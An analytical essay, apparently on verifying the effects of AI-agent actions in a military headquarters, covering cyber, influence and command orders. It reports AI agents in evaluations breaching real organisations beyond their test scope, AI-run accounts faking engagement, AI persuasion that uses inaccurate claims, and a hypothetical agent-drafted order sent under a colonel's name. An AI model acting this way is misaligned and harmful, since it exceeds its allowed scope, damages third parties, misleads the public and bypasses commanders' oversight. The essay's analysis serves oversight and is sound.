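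Easttom lists several routes by which an effect can spread, including sign-in services, remote-management tools and software updates that many organisations share. A bomb damages things near the point of impact, so assessors know roughly where to look. A cyber attack on one company may reach another on a different continent through a shared update service, and the attacker may not know that the second company exists. Before Glowing Symphony, planners estimated that there would be no collateral effects, and U.S. Cyber Command later reported that its forces had acted only against approved targets. Both statements may be true, but the first is a forecast and the second covers only the force's own conduct. Confirming that nobody else was harmed would require evidence from third parties.

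That evidence can be worth paying for. Easttom cites IBM's estimate that a data breach cost a company $4.44 million on average in 2025. If an operation has a 1 percent chance of spreading to 20 companies, at that average cost the expected loss is about $890,000. IBM's figure covers ordinary breaches, and an attack that wipes computers could cost far more.

Some effects appear only after the check is over. False data about spare parts may do nothing until someone orders the parts, and a damaged backup matters only when its owner needs it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 percent of operations of some kind work and that 70 percent of the successes show a sign within a day. If no sign has appeared by then, the chance that the operation worked anyway is

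(0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40) ≈ 31 percent

An agent that attacks again after one day with no visible effect would therefore repeat a successful operation nearly a third of the time. Bombing a generator that is already wrecked wastes a bomb, but repeating a successful cyberattack also gives defenders another chance to notice the method and block it everywhere else. The agent may then lose a capability that it had no need to use again.

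### How long discovery took in 2026

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how long it can take to discover that AI agents have attacked a network nobody meant them to attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

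A fuller account did not come until 26 August, when METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR could study the agents' behaviour because there were records of it, but OpenAI had not discovered the attack from those records before Hugging Face announced it.

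Anthropic may have taken months to discover that its models had breached three real organisations. On 30 July it disclosed the breaches, which happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The gap between April and July is an upper limit on how long discovery took, because the company may have known for some time before going public. But developers who believe an agent is working inside a test have little reason to look for its effects on anyone else's computers.

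A single agent acting every two minutes would take 5,040 actions in the week that OpenAI needed to learn that its agent had gone beyond its target. A military force could wait much longer, because an enemy ministry might repair the damage without disclosing the attack, whereas Hugging Face had good reason to announce that it had been attacked.

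## Influence operations

An influence operation tries to change what people do by changing what they know, believe or feel. Staff can't inspect a person's mind the way an operator can log in to an enemy server and read its files, so they have to infer the change from what people say and do.

Suppose a headquarters wants residents of a district to report roadside bombs before they explode. It gives an AI agent a text-message service, social media accounts and a tip-line number. By evening the agent has sent a message to 100,000 people.

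### From sent to acted on

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Usual delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The agent's log | Seconds | Almost nothing |
| Seen | Views, likes and shares | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing |
| Believed | Answers to a survey | Weeks | Thousands of interviews |
| Acted on | Calls that lead a patrol to a bomb | Weeks to months | Patrols' time and risk |

Suppose 30 percent of the recipients see the message, 10 percent of those come to believe that calling is safe and worthwhile, and 5 percent of the believers later spot a bomb and call. The 100,000 messages then produce 150 calls. If only 1 percent of the viewers believe the message, they produce 15 calls, but the agent still records 30,000 views. Views are a measure of performance available the same day, but the headquarters wanted calls, which come in over months, mixed with calls from people who would have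 phoned anyway.

Views and shares are also a poor guide to belief. People sometimes share a message to mock it, and a resident who believes it may not react online at all. An agent may even generate the views and shares itself. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported on influence campaigns that AI agents ran almost without human help. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, which relayed the report, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye had bought about 10,000 social media accounts, and AI agents operated about 1,000 of them. The company called this a research experiment and denied running influence campaigns. An agent with 1,000 accounts can give each of its messages hundreds of likes before any resident has read it, so likes fail the first test of independence.

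The Pentagon wants its own AI influence tools to come with a way of measuring results. *AIで「認知戦」強化へ 米国防総省が新たな取り組み* (Gertz, 2026), a column in a Japanese newspaper, reports a talk by Sam Gray, who oversees AI technology at the department's Strategic Capabilities Office. Gray said that operators need to know how well a narrative worked and must retrain the model if it did not work as expected. If they judge success by shares, they will get a model that is good at writing things people share. Shawn Chenoweth, who directs "cognitive advantage" at the US National Security Council, sets a harder standard in The Cipher Brief's *The Country’s First ‘Cognitive Advantage’ Chief*, saying that what matters is what people do in the real world.

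### The reach of one exposed campaign

Outsiders rarely see data on covert campaigns. In the summer of 2022, Twitter and Meta removed a network of accounts that promoted pro-Western messages in Central Asia and the Middle East, and gave researchers part of the data. Twitter named the United States and Britain as the presumed countries of origin, and Meta named the United States, but neither named a sponsor.

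Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) found that the average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data were overt accounts that declared a link to the US military.

Even these modest numbers probably overstate the audience. Some of the Facebook pages gained up to several thousand followers within weeks and later lost some of them, so the researchers suspected that the operators had bought fake followers. Two videos did reach hundreds of thousands of views. One, about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, fitted the campaign's purpose. The other showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. An agent that measured success by total views would have counted both.

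The followers were not all sympathisers either. The researchers mapped 13,946 closely connected accounts that followed the covert ones on Twitter. Of these, 17.4 percent belonged to communities that strongly supported the Iranian government, and 17.3 percent to communities that strongly opposed it. Some of the supporters may have been open to persuasion, and others may have followed the covert accounts to argue with them.

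Engagement was so low that a large effect on opinion is unlikely. The data don't rule out a small effect, because people can read a post without liking it. The data also don't show whether the two popular videos changed anyone's mind, because nobody asked the viewers.

### Measuring belief and behaviour

Four methods give evidence about the far end of the chain.

| Method | Usual delay | Main cost | Main threat to validity |
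|---|---|---|---|
| Survey before and after | Weeks | Interviews | People hide their views, or other events change them |
| Comparison group | Weeks to months | Interviews in a second area | The two areas would have changed differently anyway |
| Field experiment | Months | Interviews, and withholding the message from some people | The message spreads to people who were not meant to get it |
| Behavioural signs | Days to months | Little, if someone already keeps records | Other causes, such as bombing or hunger |

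Surveys before and after the messages show whether opinion changed, but not why. A comparison group helps explain the change. Suppose the share of residents who say they would report a bomb rises from 40 to 52 percent in the target district, and from 41 to 49 percent in a similar district that received no messages. The share rose 8 points without the messages, so the best estimate of their effect is the remaining 4 points of the target district's 12-point rise. This estimate assumes that the two districts would have changed equally without the messages, and it would be wrong if, for example, a bomb killed children in only one of them.

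In a field experiment, staff choose at random who gets the message. They might draw lots to pick 40 of 80 villages for a radio broadcast. With enough villages, this evens out differences between the groups, including those nobody thought of. But if the message reaches the other 40 villages by word of mouth, the two groups will look alike even though the broadcast worked. Commanders may also dislike withholding a message they believe in from half the district.

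Changes in behaviour are the evidence closest to what a military influence operation aims to achieve. Surrenders are easy to count because captors record prisoners' names. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces distributed leaflets urging Iraqi soldiers to surrender or defect. A prisoner holding one of these leaflets has seen the message, but may have surrendered because of bombing or hunger and picked up the leaflet on the way.

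Calls to a tip line need more careful interpretation, because they can rise when insurgents plant more bombs. Suppose patrols find, or insurgents set off, 100 bombs in the three months before the messages, and residents report 20 of them. In the next three months there are 150 bombs, and residents report 30. Calls have risen by half, but residents reported one in five bombs in both periods, so there is no sign that they became more willing to call.

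### How many people a survey needs

Most messages change few minds, and small changes take very large surveys to detect. Suppose 50 percent of people in a comparison group say they would report a bomb, and the staff want to be able to detect a rise to 52 percent among people who received the message. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the message has no effect. They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

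n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48] / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800

In the first bracket, 1.96 reflects the risk of a false alarm that the staff have accepted, and 0.84 reflects the accepted risk of missing a real effect. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. The effect size is squared in the denominator, so detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times as large.

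| Change to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 50 to 55 percent | About 1,600 |
| 50 to 52 percent | About 9,800 |
| 50 to 51 percent | About 39,000 |

Interviewing two groups of 9,800 people would cost $392,000 at an assumed $20 for each of the 19,600 interviews. If each interviewer manages eight a day, a team of 50 needs 49 working days. By then, a message from the first day may be out of date.

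The formula also assumes that people are chosen independently. A radio broadcast reaches a whole village, and neighbours tend to think alike, so the fiftieth interview in a village adds less information than the first. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interviews per village and ρ is the correlation between neighbours' answers. With 50 interviews per village and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The staff then need about 33,800 people in each group, spread over 676 villages, and a district may not have that many villages.

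### What RAND found in Afghanistan

Few of the influence efforts in Afghanistan came near this standard. *U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan* (Munoz, 2012), published by the US research organisation RAND, reviewed the US military's work there from 2001 to 2010. Nobody had kept a central record of different units' messages or their effects. The military had not systematically tested how audiences reacted, and officers back from the field complained of a general lack of measures of effectiveness.

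RAND therefore had to grade the campaigns by judgement, drawing on field reports, opinion polls and interviews. It rated three of nine major themes as effective up to 2005 and mixed after that, and four as mixed throughout. It rated the other two as ineffective: the argument that the war on terror justified the American intervention, and the offer of rewards for capturing al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders.

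One theme that became less persuasive was that democracy benefits Afghanistan and everyone should vote. RAND attributed this more to disillusionment with a corrupt government that could not provide security than to the messages themselves. A before-and-after survey would have shown the campaign failing, even though the same leaflets might have worked under a better government.

The rewards also show that people can believe a message without acting on it. Many Afghans feared that their government could not protect them from Taliban revenge once foreign troops left, according to RAND's *U.S. Military's Efforts to Influence Afghan Population Have Grown Less Effective* (2012). Someone with that fear could believe a reward poster and still not come forward with information.

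The existing opinion polls were poorly suited to the purpose. One widely cited national poll, which showed opinion improving in the winter of 2009–10, questioned 1,500 people. By the formula above, comparing two polls of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more. Pashtuns, the most important audience, made up roughly 42 percent of the population. If the sample mirrored the country, it included about 630 of them, enough to reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more. RAND recommended district-level polls tied to particular campaigns instead.

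Local interviews had a different weakness, in that residents may not have answered truthfully. One American officer conducted more than 200 interviews in uniform and body armour, with armed soldiers and police nearby, and acknowledged that this might have skewed the answers. He cited the Pashtun saying that a single "no" is worth a thousand "yeses", explaining that a "yes" tends to bring more questions while a "no" may end them. A wary resident therefore had a reason to say no whatever the truth was.

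Some messages reached their audience and did harm that a delivery log would not show. US troops dropped footballs printed with the flags of coalition countries from helicopters. The Saudi flag carries the Islamic declaration of faith, and some Afghans thought it blasphemous to kick it.

Officers also complained about slow approvals, which could hold up a leaflet for a month when they needed it within a day. An AI agent could write messages much faster, but interviews would take as long as before. The covert campaign in Central Asia posted almost 200 times a day at its peak. At that pace, an agent would publish nearly 8,400 posts in the six weeks it might take to run a survey, and the survey could not show which of them had made a difference.

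### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence that AI can change what people say they believe comes from four experiments run in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments, which included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned them at random to a text conversation with an AI system that argued for the statement, a human who did the same, or, for comparison, an AI that chatted about something neutral. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards the participants rated the statement again.

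| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All but the first group of human debaters competed for a top prize of £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed its lead but did not remove it. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI's messages to about the length and speed of a debater's. Under this limit, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 normally. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the persuasive effect.

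Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally associated with persuasion. A headquarters that forbids falsehoods therefore cannot tell from a survey of changed opinions whether an agent used them, so someone also has to read the messages.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

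These results are strong because the researchers randomly assigned who talked to whom and chose their main measures in advance. But most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

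A headquarters could not use these figures to confirm that its own campaign had worked. Everyone in the experiment's AI group received the message because they were paid to sit through the conversation, whereas a military agent has to find willing listeners. If 1 percent of a population holds such a conversation, a 12.9-point effect on them raises the population average by about 0.13 points. A yes-or-no survey would need more than two million people in each group to detect a shift that small.

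A participant who gives away 21 pence also risks far less than a soldier who deserts and may be shot. The participants had chosen to take part in online studies and talked with strangers about British policy. A resident of a war zone also hears from relatives, clerics and the other side, and may distrust any message from an unknown number. The researchers note that long text conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

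### Planning the measurement first

Researchers who think influence can be assessed blame much of the past failure on timing, because staff often waited until a campaign was over to ask what it had achieved. *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade* (Paul, 2017) reports that the US Defense Department was spending more than $250 million a year on these efforts. Five percent of $250 million would have paid for 625,000 interviews at $20 each, or about 32 surveys of the size in the example. Lack of money is therefore a weak reason for a large programme not to measure its effects, though it may be a good reason for a battalion.

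Paul recommends starting with a specific, measurable objective and a deadline, then working backwards to the activities meant to achieve it. For the tip line, the objective might be to raise the share of bombs reported by residents from 20 to 30 percent within six months. Before residents call, they must believe that nobody will expose them, and to believe that, they must hear it from someone they trust, perhaps a village elder. The staff can then choose a measure for each step and also track signs of failure, such as insurgents punishing callers.

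This plan makes a disappointing result more useful. In an earlier handbook with the same main title, Paul, Yeats and colleagues (2015) distinguish between a programme that failed and a theory that was wrong. If the elders never passed on the message, the programme failed, and the staff can try again. If everyone heard and believed the message but still nobody called, the theory was wrong, and sending more messages would not help.

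The handbook also calls for a baseline, which can greatly reduce the number of people a survey needs. When staff question the same people before and after an operation, they can subtract much of the variation between individuals. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, the required sample falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of its original size, so about 5,000 people in each group give the same precision as 9,800 without a baseline. The British experiments used this method and also averaged three questions on a fine scale, which helps explain how they could detect a 1.9-point effect months later.

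An AI agent could make some experiments easier. It could withhold its message from a random half of the people who agree to a conversation, and a separate team could survey both halves. The team would need only about 240 people in each half to detect an immediate effect as large as the British one. The result would apply only to people who agree to talk, but it would be far better evidence than a count of views. The team would have to control the random draw, because an agent that chose its own listeners could pick people who already held the view it was promoting.

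The record gives less reason for confidence than the method does. Paul's worked example uses a fictional scenario, and *Information Operations* (Munoz and Dick, 2015) reports that the military made little progress on measures of effectiveness in Afghanistan in the five years after 2010. Good planning also can't ensure that there are enough events to count. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of bombs reported to a tip line, with the usual statistical power, the staff would need about 290 bombs in each period. And survey teams can't go door to door in enemy-held territory.

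Planners can sometimes avoid these difficulties by aiming at behaviour that is easy to see. *Start with the End* (Jasper, Puttonen and colleagues, 2023), written for the Dutch army, argues that a change in belief has little value if it does not lead to useful behaviour. One of its examples is Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception of 1944, which was meant to keep German divisions near Calais while the invasion landed in Normandy. The Allies could look for those divisions without having to measure anyone's beliefs. The Germans also had their own reasons to expect a landing at Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, so the divisions' presence there did not prove that the deception had worked. But for the troops landing in Normandy, where the divisions were mattered much more than why they were there.

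## Orders to subordinate and allied forces

An order is also meant to change what people do, but these people are on the same side and will usually report what they have done. Suppose the headquarters planning the raid on the command post wants an allied brigade to block the road north of it from 0230, to keep enemy reinforcements out. An AI agent drafts and sends the order. Unlike a software tool, which would execute the command or return an error, the brigade commander has to work out what the headquarters wants and decide whether it is sensible, and may need permission from another government.

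Armies want their subordinates to use this judgement. The US Army's approach to command "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution", according to the definition Matei and Reed quote. A company with orders to hold a bridge may see the enemy wading across two kilometres upstream and move there to stop them. A tracking screen would show that the company had left its post, and an agent that knew only the wording of the order would report disobedience, although the company was doing what the order was for.

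### Five stages of compliance

| Stage | What can confirm it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | An acknowledgement from the brigade | A clerk has the order, but the commander is asleep |
| Understanding | A read-back, or the brigade's own plan | The brigade repeats the words but misreads them |
| Consent | A yes from the commander and, if needed, the government | The yes is only polite |
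| Execution | Tracking of the vehicles, or a drone over the road | The troops are there but let traffic through |
| Result | No reinforcements reach the command post | The enemy never sent any |

The brigade's own plan can reveal a misunderstanding that a read-back would miss. If the brigade says it will put its checkpoint at a crossroads south of the river, the headquarters learns that the two staffs mean different roads.

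Allies can also use the same word differently. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) opens with member states' objections. The United States objects that NATO defines "target" more broadly than US doctrine does, and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine. It also rejects a passage under which a hospital that the enemy uses as a command post keeps its protected status while it still treats patients. Two allied officers could both read back an order to attack that command post correctly, and one could still refuse to carry it out.

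A liaison officer posted from one headquarters to another can help at every stage up to execution. The officer can hear whether the brigade's staff are preparing to move, ask why if they aren't, and report over a separate radio. Wesley Clark, then NATO's supreme commander, told PBS that in June 1999 he learned from his liaison officer for the Russians that a Russian column had crossed from Bosnia into Yugoslavia. But liaison officers see only what their hosts let them see, and they may report less critically on people they work with every day.

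### What officers report to their own army

A force's own units can send false reports even when nobody wants the mission to fail. Wong and Gerras (2015) studied this in the US Army for *Lying to Ourselves*, holding discussions with scores of officers, including captains at two training bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

The Army required more training than it allowed time for. A 2002 study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, so even a company that did nothing else could have completed only about 86 percent of it. Units could rarely report that they had not complied, so they did some tasks properly and reported the others as done without doing them.

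Most discussions began with denials, and admissions usually came after about 20 minutes. One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would all break down if anyone told him to move them. In one brigade, reporting deadlines were so early that companies had to describe events that had not happened yet.

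Some of the examples came from war zones. One senior officer said that units left enemy contacts unreported because reporting each one required a set of slides. A captain with four hours between missions copied old slides about similar incidents. A colonel said that ratings of partner forces were low when an American unit arrived and had risen by the time it left. An agent that took those ratings literally would conclude that each American unit improved its partners and that the improvement disappeared whenever a new unit took over.

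*Lying to Ourselves* does not measure how common false reports are. Wong and Gerras did not use a random sample, and they chose which quotations to print, so their claim that officers routinely lie is stronger than their evidence supports. Much of that evidence also concerns paperwork, and an officer who invents the date of a counselling session may still report a battle truthfully. But there were too few training days to meet every requirement, and that finding does not depend on anyone's testimony.

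Pentagon staff told Wong and Gerras that they knew the compliance data were wrong, and some had submitted such data themselves. An AI agent that summarises the same database may have only the 100 percent figure, without the staff's reasons for doubting it. It could also make the problem worse by asking for more reports. A platoon leader who has to write a five-minute status report every hour would spend two hours a day on them, but could copy the previous report in seconds.

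Wong and Gerras argue that officers find it easier to tick a box falsely than to tell the same lie to a superior's face. If they are right, a phone call from an officer who asks one specific question may produce better evidence than 20 fields in a form. The headquarters should also make "not done" an acceptable answer, because a report of success is weak evidence when subordinates aren't free to report failure.

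### Pristina airfield, 1999

Governments in an alliance keep the right to refuse orders. Under what NATO officers called the red card, a government or the commander of its contingent could refuse an order that went against the national interest. *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* (Fox, 1999) explains the rule behind this: a NATO commander with "operational control" may give orders only for the mission that the governments have endorsed.

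On 11 June 1999, as NATO prepared to enter Kosovo, the Russian column was heading for Pristina airfield. Clark told PBS that he ordered Mike Jackson, the British general commanding NATO's KFOR force, to prepare to land four airborne companies there first. NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, had assured Clark that he had the authority. British paratroopers waited in Macedonia with their helicopters' engines running, but the operation did not go ahead, and the Russians took the airfield.

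Jackson reportedly told Clark that he would not start the Third World War for him. The Independent's *General Jackson refused orders* relays a *Newsweek* account that both men then sought political backing and only Jackson got it. Fox writes that Jackson "did not exactly refuse the order" but made clear that the French, the Americans and finally the British were using their red cards. Admiral James Ellis, an American, supported Jackson and referred Clark's request for helicopters to Washington, where General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with his British counterpart not to endorse the plan. Shelton later told a Senate committee he found Jackson's actions "troubling".

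Clark told PBS that the outcome was a policy decision not to contest the Russian move, and rejected the suggestion that a general had disobeyed him. At the time, a Downing Street spokesman admitted only that "discussions" had taken place between the two generals, according to The Irish Times' *'Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions*.

The accounts also seem to describe more than one order. Forces News' *Obituary former British Army chief General Sir Mike Jackson dies aged 80* says that Clark ordered Jackson to block the runway. The singer James Blunt, then a British officer, recalled an order to "overpower" the Russians when about 200 of them were already pointing weapons at his men. Forces News describes Clark as Jackson's immediate superior, but a minister told the UK Parliament that Jackson reported to Ellis. An agent that relied on the obituary would leave out Ellis, the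 admiral who took the matter to Washington.

Clark lacked consent for his order, which depended on decisions in several capitals. A read-back would not have helped him, because Jackson already understood the order. Drone footage of the paratroopers could also have misled him, since troops waiting beside running helicopters look as if they are about to carry out an order. Anyone at the airfield could see that the Russians had arrived first, but accounts still disagree about whether Jackson refused.

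### National restrictions after Pristina

Consent can also end after troops have started to carry out an order. During unrest in Mitrovica in February 2000, the KFOR commander sent American troops to reinforce the French sector. According to *Disjointed War*, a RAND study, Washington insisted that they return to their own sector, arguing that their absence would endanger the American position there. A sensor could have confirmed that the Americans were in the French sector, but not that they would stay.

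NATO had intended to let the KFOR commander move forces between sectors, but the contributing countries refused to implement the arrangement. *Disjointed War* found that only British troops were readily available outside their own sector. The American general Michael Short told the US Senate that France had also repeatedly vetoed bombing targets during the earlier air campaign (Tully 1999).

In Afghanistan, many governments in the NATO-led force set restrictions, known as caveats, on where their troops could go or what they could do. Germany, for example, kept most of its soldiers in the north. At a summit in Riga in November 2006, NATO governments eased some of the caveats and agreed that their troops could help allies in an emergency. Someone still had to decide what counted as an emergency, possibly while the unit asking for help was under fire.

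An AI agent could check each order against a list of known caveats in seconds, which would prevent some useless requests. But the list would not include decisions that governments had yet to make. At Pristina, national governments decided within hours, in response to the order. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine no longer mentions a "Red Card Holder", but it still has a section on national approvals.

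### An ally who acknowledges and delays

Suppose that at 0150 the allied brigade acknowledges the order to block the road and replies that it will comply. At 0215 its vehicles are still parked, and its staff say they are waiting for fuel. That may be true, or the brigade may be waiting for its government, or it may have decided not to go and not want to say so.

With invented figures, say that 80 percent of such brigades reach the road in time. If 98 percent of those acknowledge the order, and so do 95 percent of the brigades that arrive late or not at all, the acknowledgement raises the estimate only to 80.5 percent. Movement is much more informative. Suppose 90 percent of the brigades that will be on time are moving by 0215, compared with 20 percent of the others. If the vehicles have not moved, the chance that the brigade will be on time is

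(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 33 percent

The headquarters then has 45 minutes before the raid to find another unit or call it off. It can act that early only if somebody planned a check for 0215. If the first check is at 0230, when the road should already be blocked, only 30 minutes remain.

The headquarters should also ask directly whether the brigade has its government's permission. A commander who would be embarrassed to refuse may find it easier to answer "not yet". An agent that records this reply as "accepted" would lose the most useful information in it, which is that the brigade does not yet have permission.

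### An order that no commander gave

Matei and Reed describe AI in a headquarters as a digital extension of the commander's staff. They relay a warning that people who trust a reliable system too much could let it command them in practice. There is no public case of a unit acting on an AI-drafted order that it mistook for a commander's, so the details here are hypothetical.

A colonel asks an agent for three ways to protect a supply route. The agent writes each as a complete order and saves it in a shared folder. Another program sends the second order to a company under the colonel's name. The company acknowledges it, explains its plan correctly, and moves to a ridge at 0220. A drone confirms that the company is in the ordered position, so every check of compliance passes. But a bridge is unguarded because the colonel believes the company is there.

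As with the school at Minab, checking the result against the order cannot reveal that the order was wrong. The company has to confirm, through a channel the agent cannot write to, that the colonel approved the order. A phone call would do if the company recognises the colonel's voice or uses a code word. A digital signature also works if the key is on a device that only the colonel controls.

A signature shows that the colonel approved the order, but not that the colonel read it. Wong and Gerras describe officers who glance at an 1,800-word computer policy and then confirm that they have read it. A colonel who signs 40 drafts a night may treat the drafts the same way. For an order that sends troops into danger, the company could ask the colonel to explain its purpose, which is hard to do without having read it.

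Recipients' judgement also offers some protection. In *How James Blunt saved us from World War 3*, Blunt recalls that his unit queried the order at the airfield partly because words such as "destroy" seemed unusual. Jackson then told the unit to encircle the airfield instead. This is one participant's recollection, but it shows how odd wording can lead recipients to question an order. An agent that has learned from the colonel's past orders may write just as the colonel does, so its wording would give the company no reason to query an order.

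### Recalling an order

Suppose a colonel mistakenly orders a company to move to a ridge. At 0210 the colonel can cancel the move with one message, and the company loses only a little sleep. By 0300 the company has used fuel, and the enemy may have seen it. If it has opened fire by 0330, a recall can stop further firing but cannot undo the shots already fired. The time available to find the mistake therefore depends on when the troops first do something irreversible, which may be well before they report the task complete.

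A recall is an order, so the recipients must receive it, understand it and believe it, and they have reason to doubt it because an enemy could send a false one. It also has to reach everyone who has the original order. If a brigade passes an order to three battalions, each battalion to three companies and each company to three platoons, the recall takes 39 messages. If each message has a 98 percent chance of getting through, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all 27 platoons receive the recall is 0.98³⁹, or about 45 percent. On average, one or two platoons would carry on with the original order.

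Acknowledgements can show which platoons have not replied to a recall, although on unreliable links a missing reply does not prove that the recall failed. A recall sent to an ally may also come too late to protect a secret, because an allied staff that received the order by mistake knows what the headquarters was considering, even if none of its troops moved.

### Watching an ally

The headquarters could put a drone over the allied brigade's vehicle park and find out at 0215 whether the vehicles had left. The flight might cost little, but the brigade would probably notice it and conclude that the headquarters did not believe its reports. Its staff might then share less information, including the early warnings that no camera could provide. According to the US Army doctrine that Matei and Reed quote, mission command needs "mutual trust and shared understanding", so surveillance that damages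 trust can make the next order less likely to work.

A force's own units may react in a similar way. Matei and Reed note that senior commanders with a clear view of the battlefield can be tempted to micromanage every tactical decision. A company commander who expects a call about each detour may stop making them, even when one is needed to respond to an enemy crossing upstream.

A drone over the road would cause less offence, because the headquarters needs to watch for enemy reinforcements anyway. It would show whether the road was blocked but could not warn of a late start. The two headquarters could get that warning by agreeing before the operation to share the positions of both forces' vehicles. The ally could still falsify its own positions, but it could also check on the headquarters, and neither side would be monitored without its knowledge.

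## The classes compared

The table compares ten classes of action that an AI agent in a headquarters might start in a single night, such as an order to an allied brigade. It shows how easily somebody can confirm the nearest effect of each, assuming clear weather, working radio links and enough analysts. Words in italics rest on published sources or documented cases. The rest are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably disagree with some of them.

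| Action | Nearest observable effect | Independent sensor | Usual delay | Relative cost | Ease of faking | What stays unconfirmed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on an exposed object | *Crater or wreck* | *Satellite*, separately crewed drone | Minutes by drone, *about a day by satellite* | Low: *about $800 to $8,800 a picture* | *Decoys work against distant cameras* | *Effect on the wider target system* | No |
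| Strike on a buried or hidden object | *Hole in a roof or ridge, blocked entrance* | *Inspectors on the site* | Months, *17 so far at Iranian plants* | High | Easy: the enemy can cover the site | *Condition of what is inside* | No |
| Own movement or delivery | Vehicle or cargo at its destination | *Radar, dock camera*, recipient | Seconds to *two days* | Low | *Easy for self-reports*, harder for radar | Whether the cargo still meets the need | Mostly, until contact with the enemy |
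| Own transmission | Signal on the air, *reply from the recipient* | Separate receiver, recipient | Seconds | Very low | Hard while the keys are safe | Whether the recipient acts on it | A correction can follow, but the enemy may have listened |
| Jamming | Requests to resend, *drone flying in circles* | Listening post, *microphones* | Minutes, or days to find a wreck | Moderate | Easy: operators can stage complaints | *Signal strength at the enemy's receiver* | The link recovers, a crashed drone does not |
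| Cyber action on own network | *Changed setting*, closed weakness | *Separate audit program* | Hours | Low | Hard, unless *an intruder alters the screens* | Whether an intruder has another way in | Usually, from backups |
| Cyber action on an adversary's network | *Machines offline or removed* | *Someone who already counts the machines* | *45 minutes to several months* | High | Easy through the attacker's own access | *Cause, spread to third parties* | Only with access or the owner's help |
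| Influence operation | *Survey answers, changed behaviour* | Separate survey team | Weeks to months | High: thousands of interviews | *Easy for views and likes* | *Whether the message caused the change* | No recall, though *much of the effect may fade* |
| Order to own unit | Troops in the ordered place | Drone, officer on the spot | Minutes to hours | Low | *Easy on forms*, harder in the field | Whether they did the task properly | Until the first irreversible step |
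| Order to an ally | Vehicles on the move | *Liaison officer*, drone | Minutes to hours | Low in money, possibly high in trust | Easy: a polite yes is enough | *Whether the government will consent* | Troops can turn back, but the ally has read the order |

### Reading the table

A force's own transmissions and actions on its own networks are the easiest to confirm, followed by its own movements and orders to its own units. Strikes on exposed objects and orders to allies come next, then jamming, cyber actions against an adversary and influence operations, with strikes on buried objects last. The ranking is more certain at the two ends than in the middle. For example, a jamming crew with a good listening post might learn more in an hour than a liaison officer whose hosts restrict his access.

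The classes that are easiest and hardest to confirm differ mainly in who controls the place where the effect appears. A force can inspect its own computers whenever it likes, and it can photograph an open road from above even if the enemy holds it, but it can't enter an enemy tunnel. The type of sensor matters less. A headquarters can use a radio receiver to confirm its own broadcast within seconds, but a jamming crew can't use the same receiver to confirm that its jamming worked.

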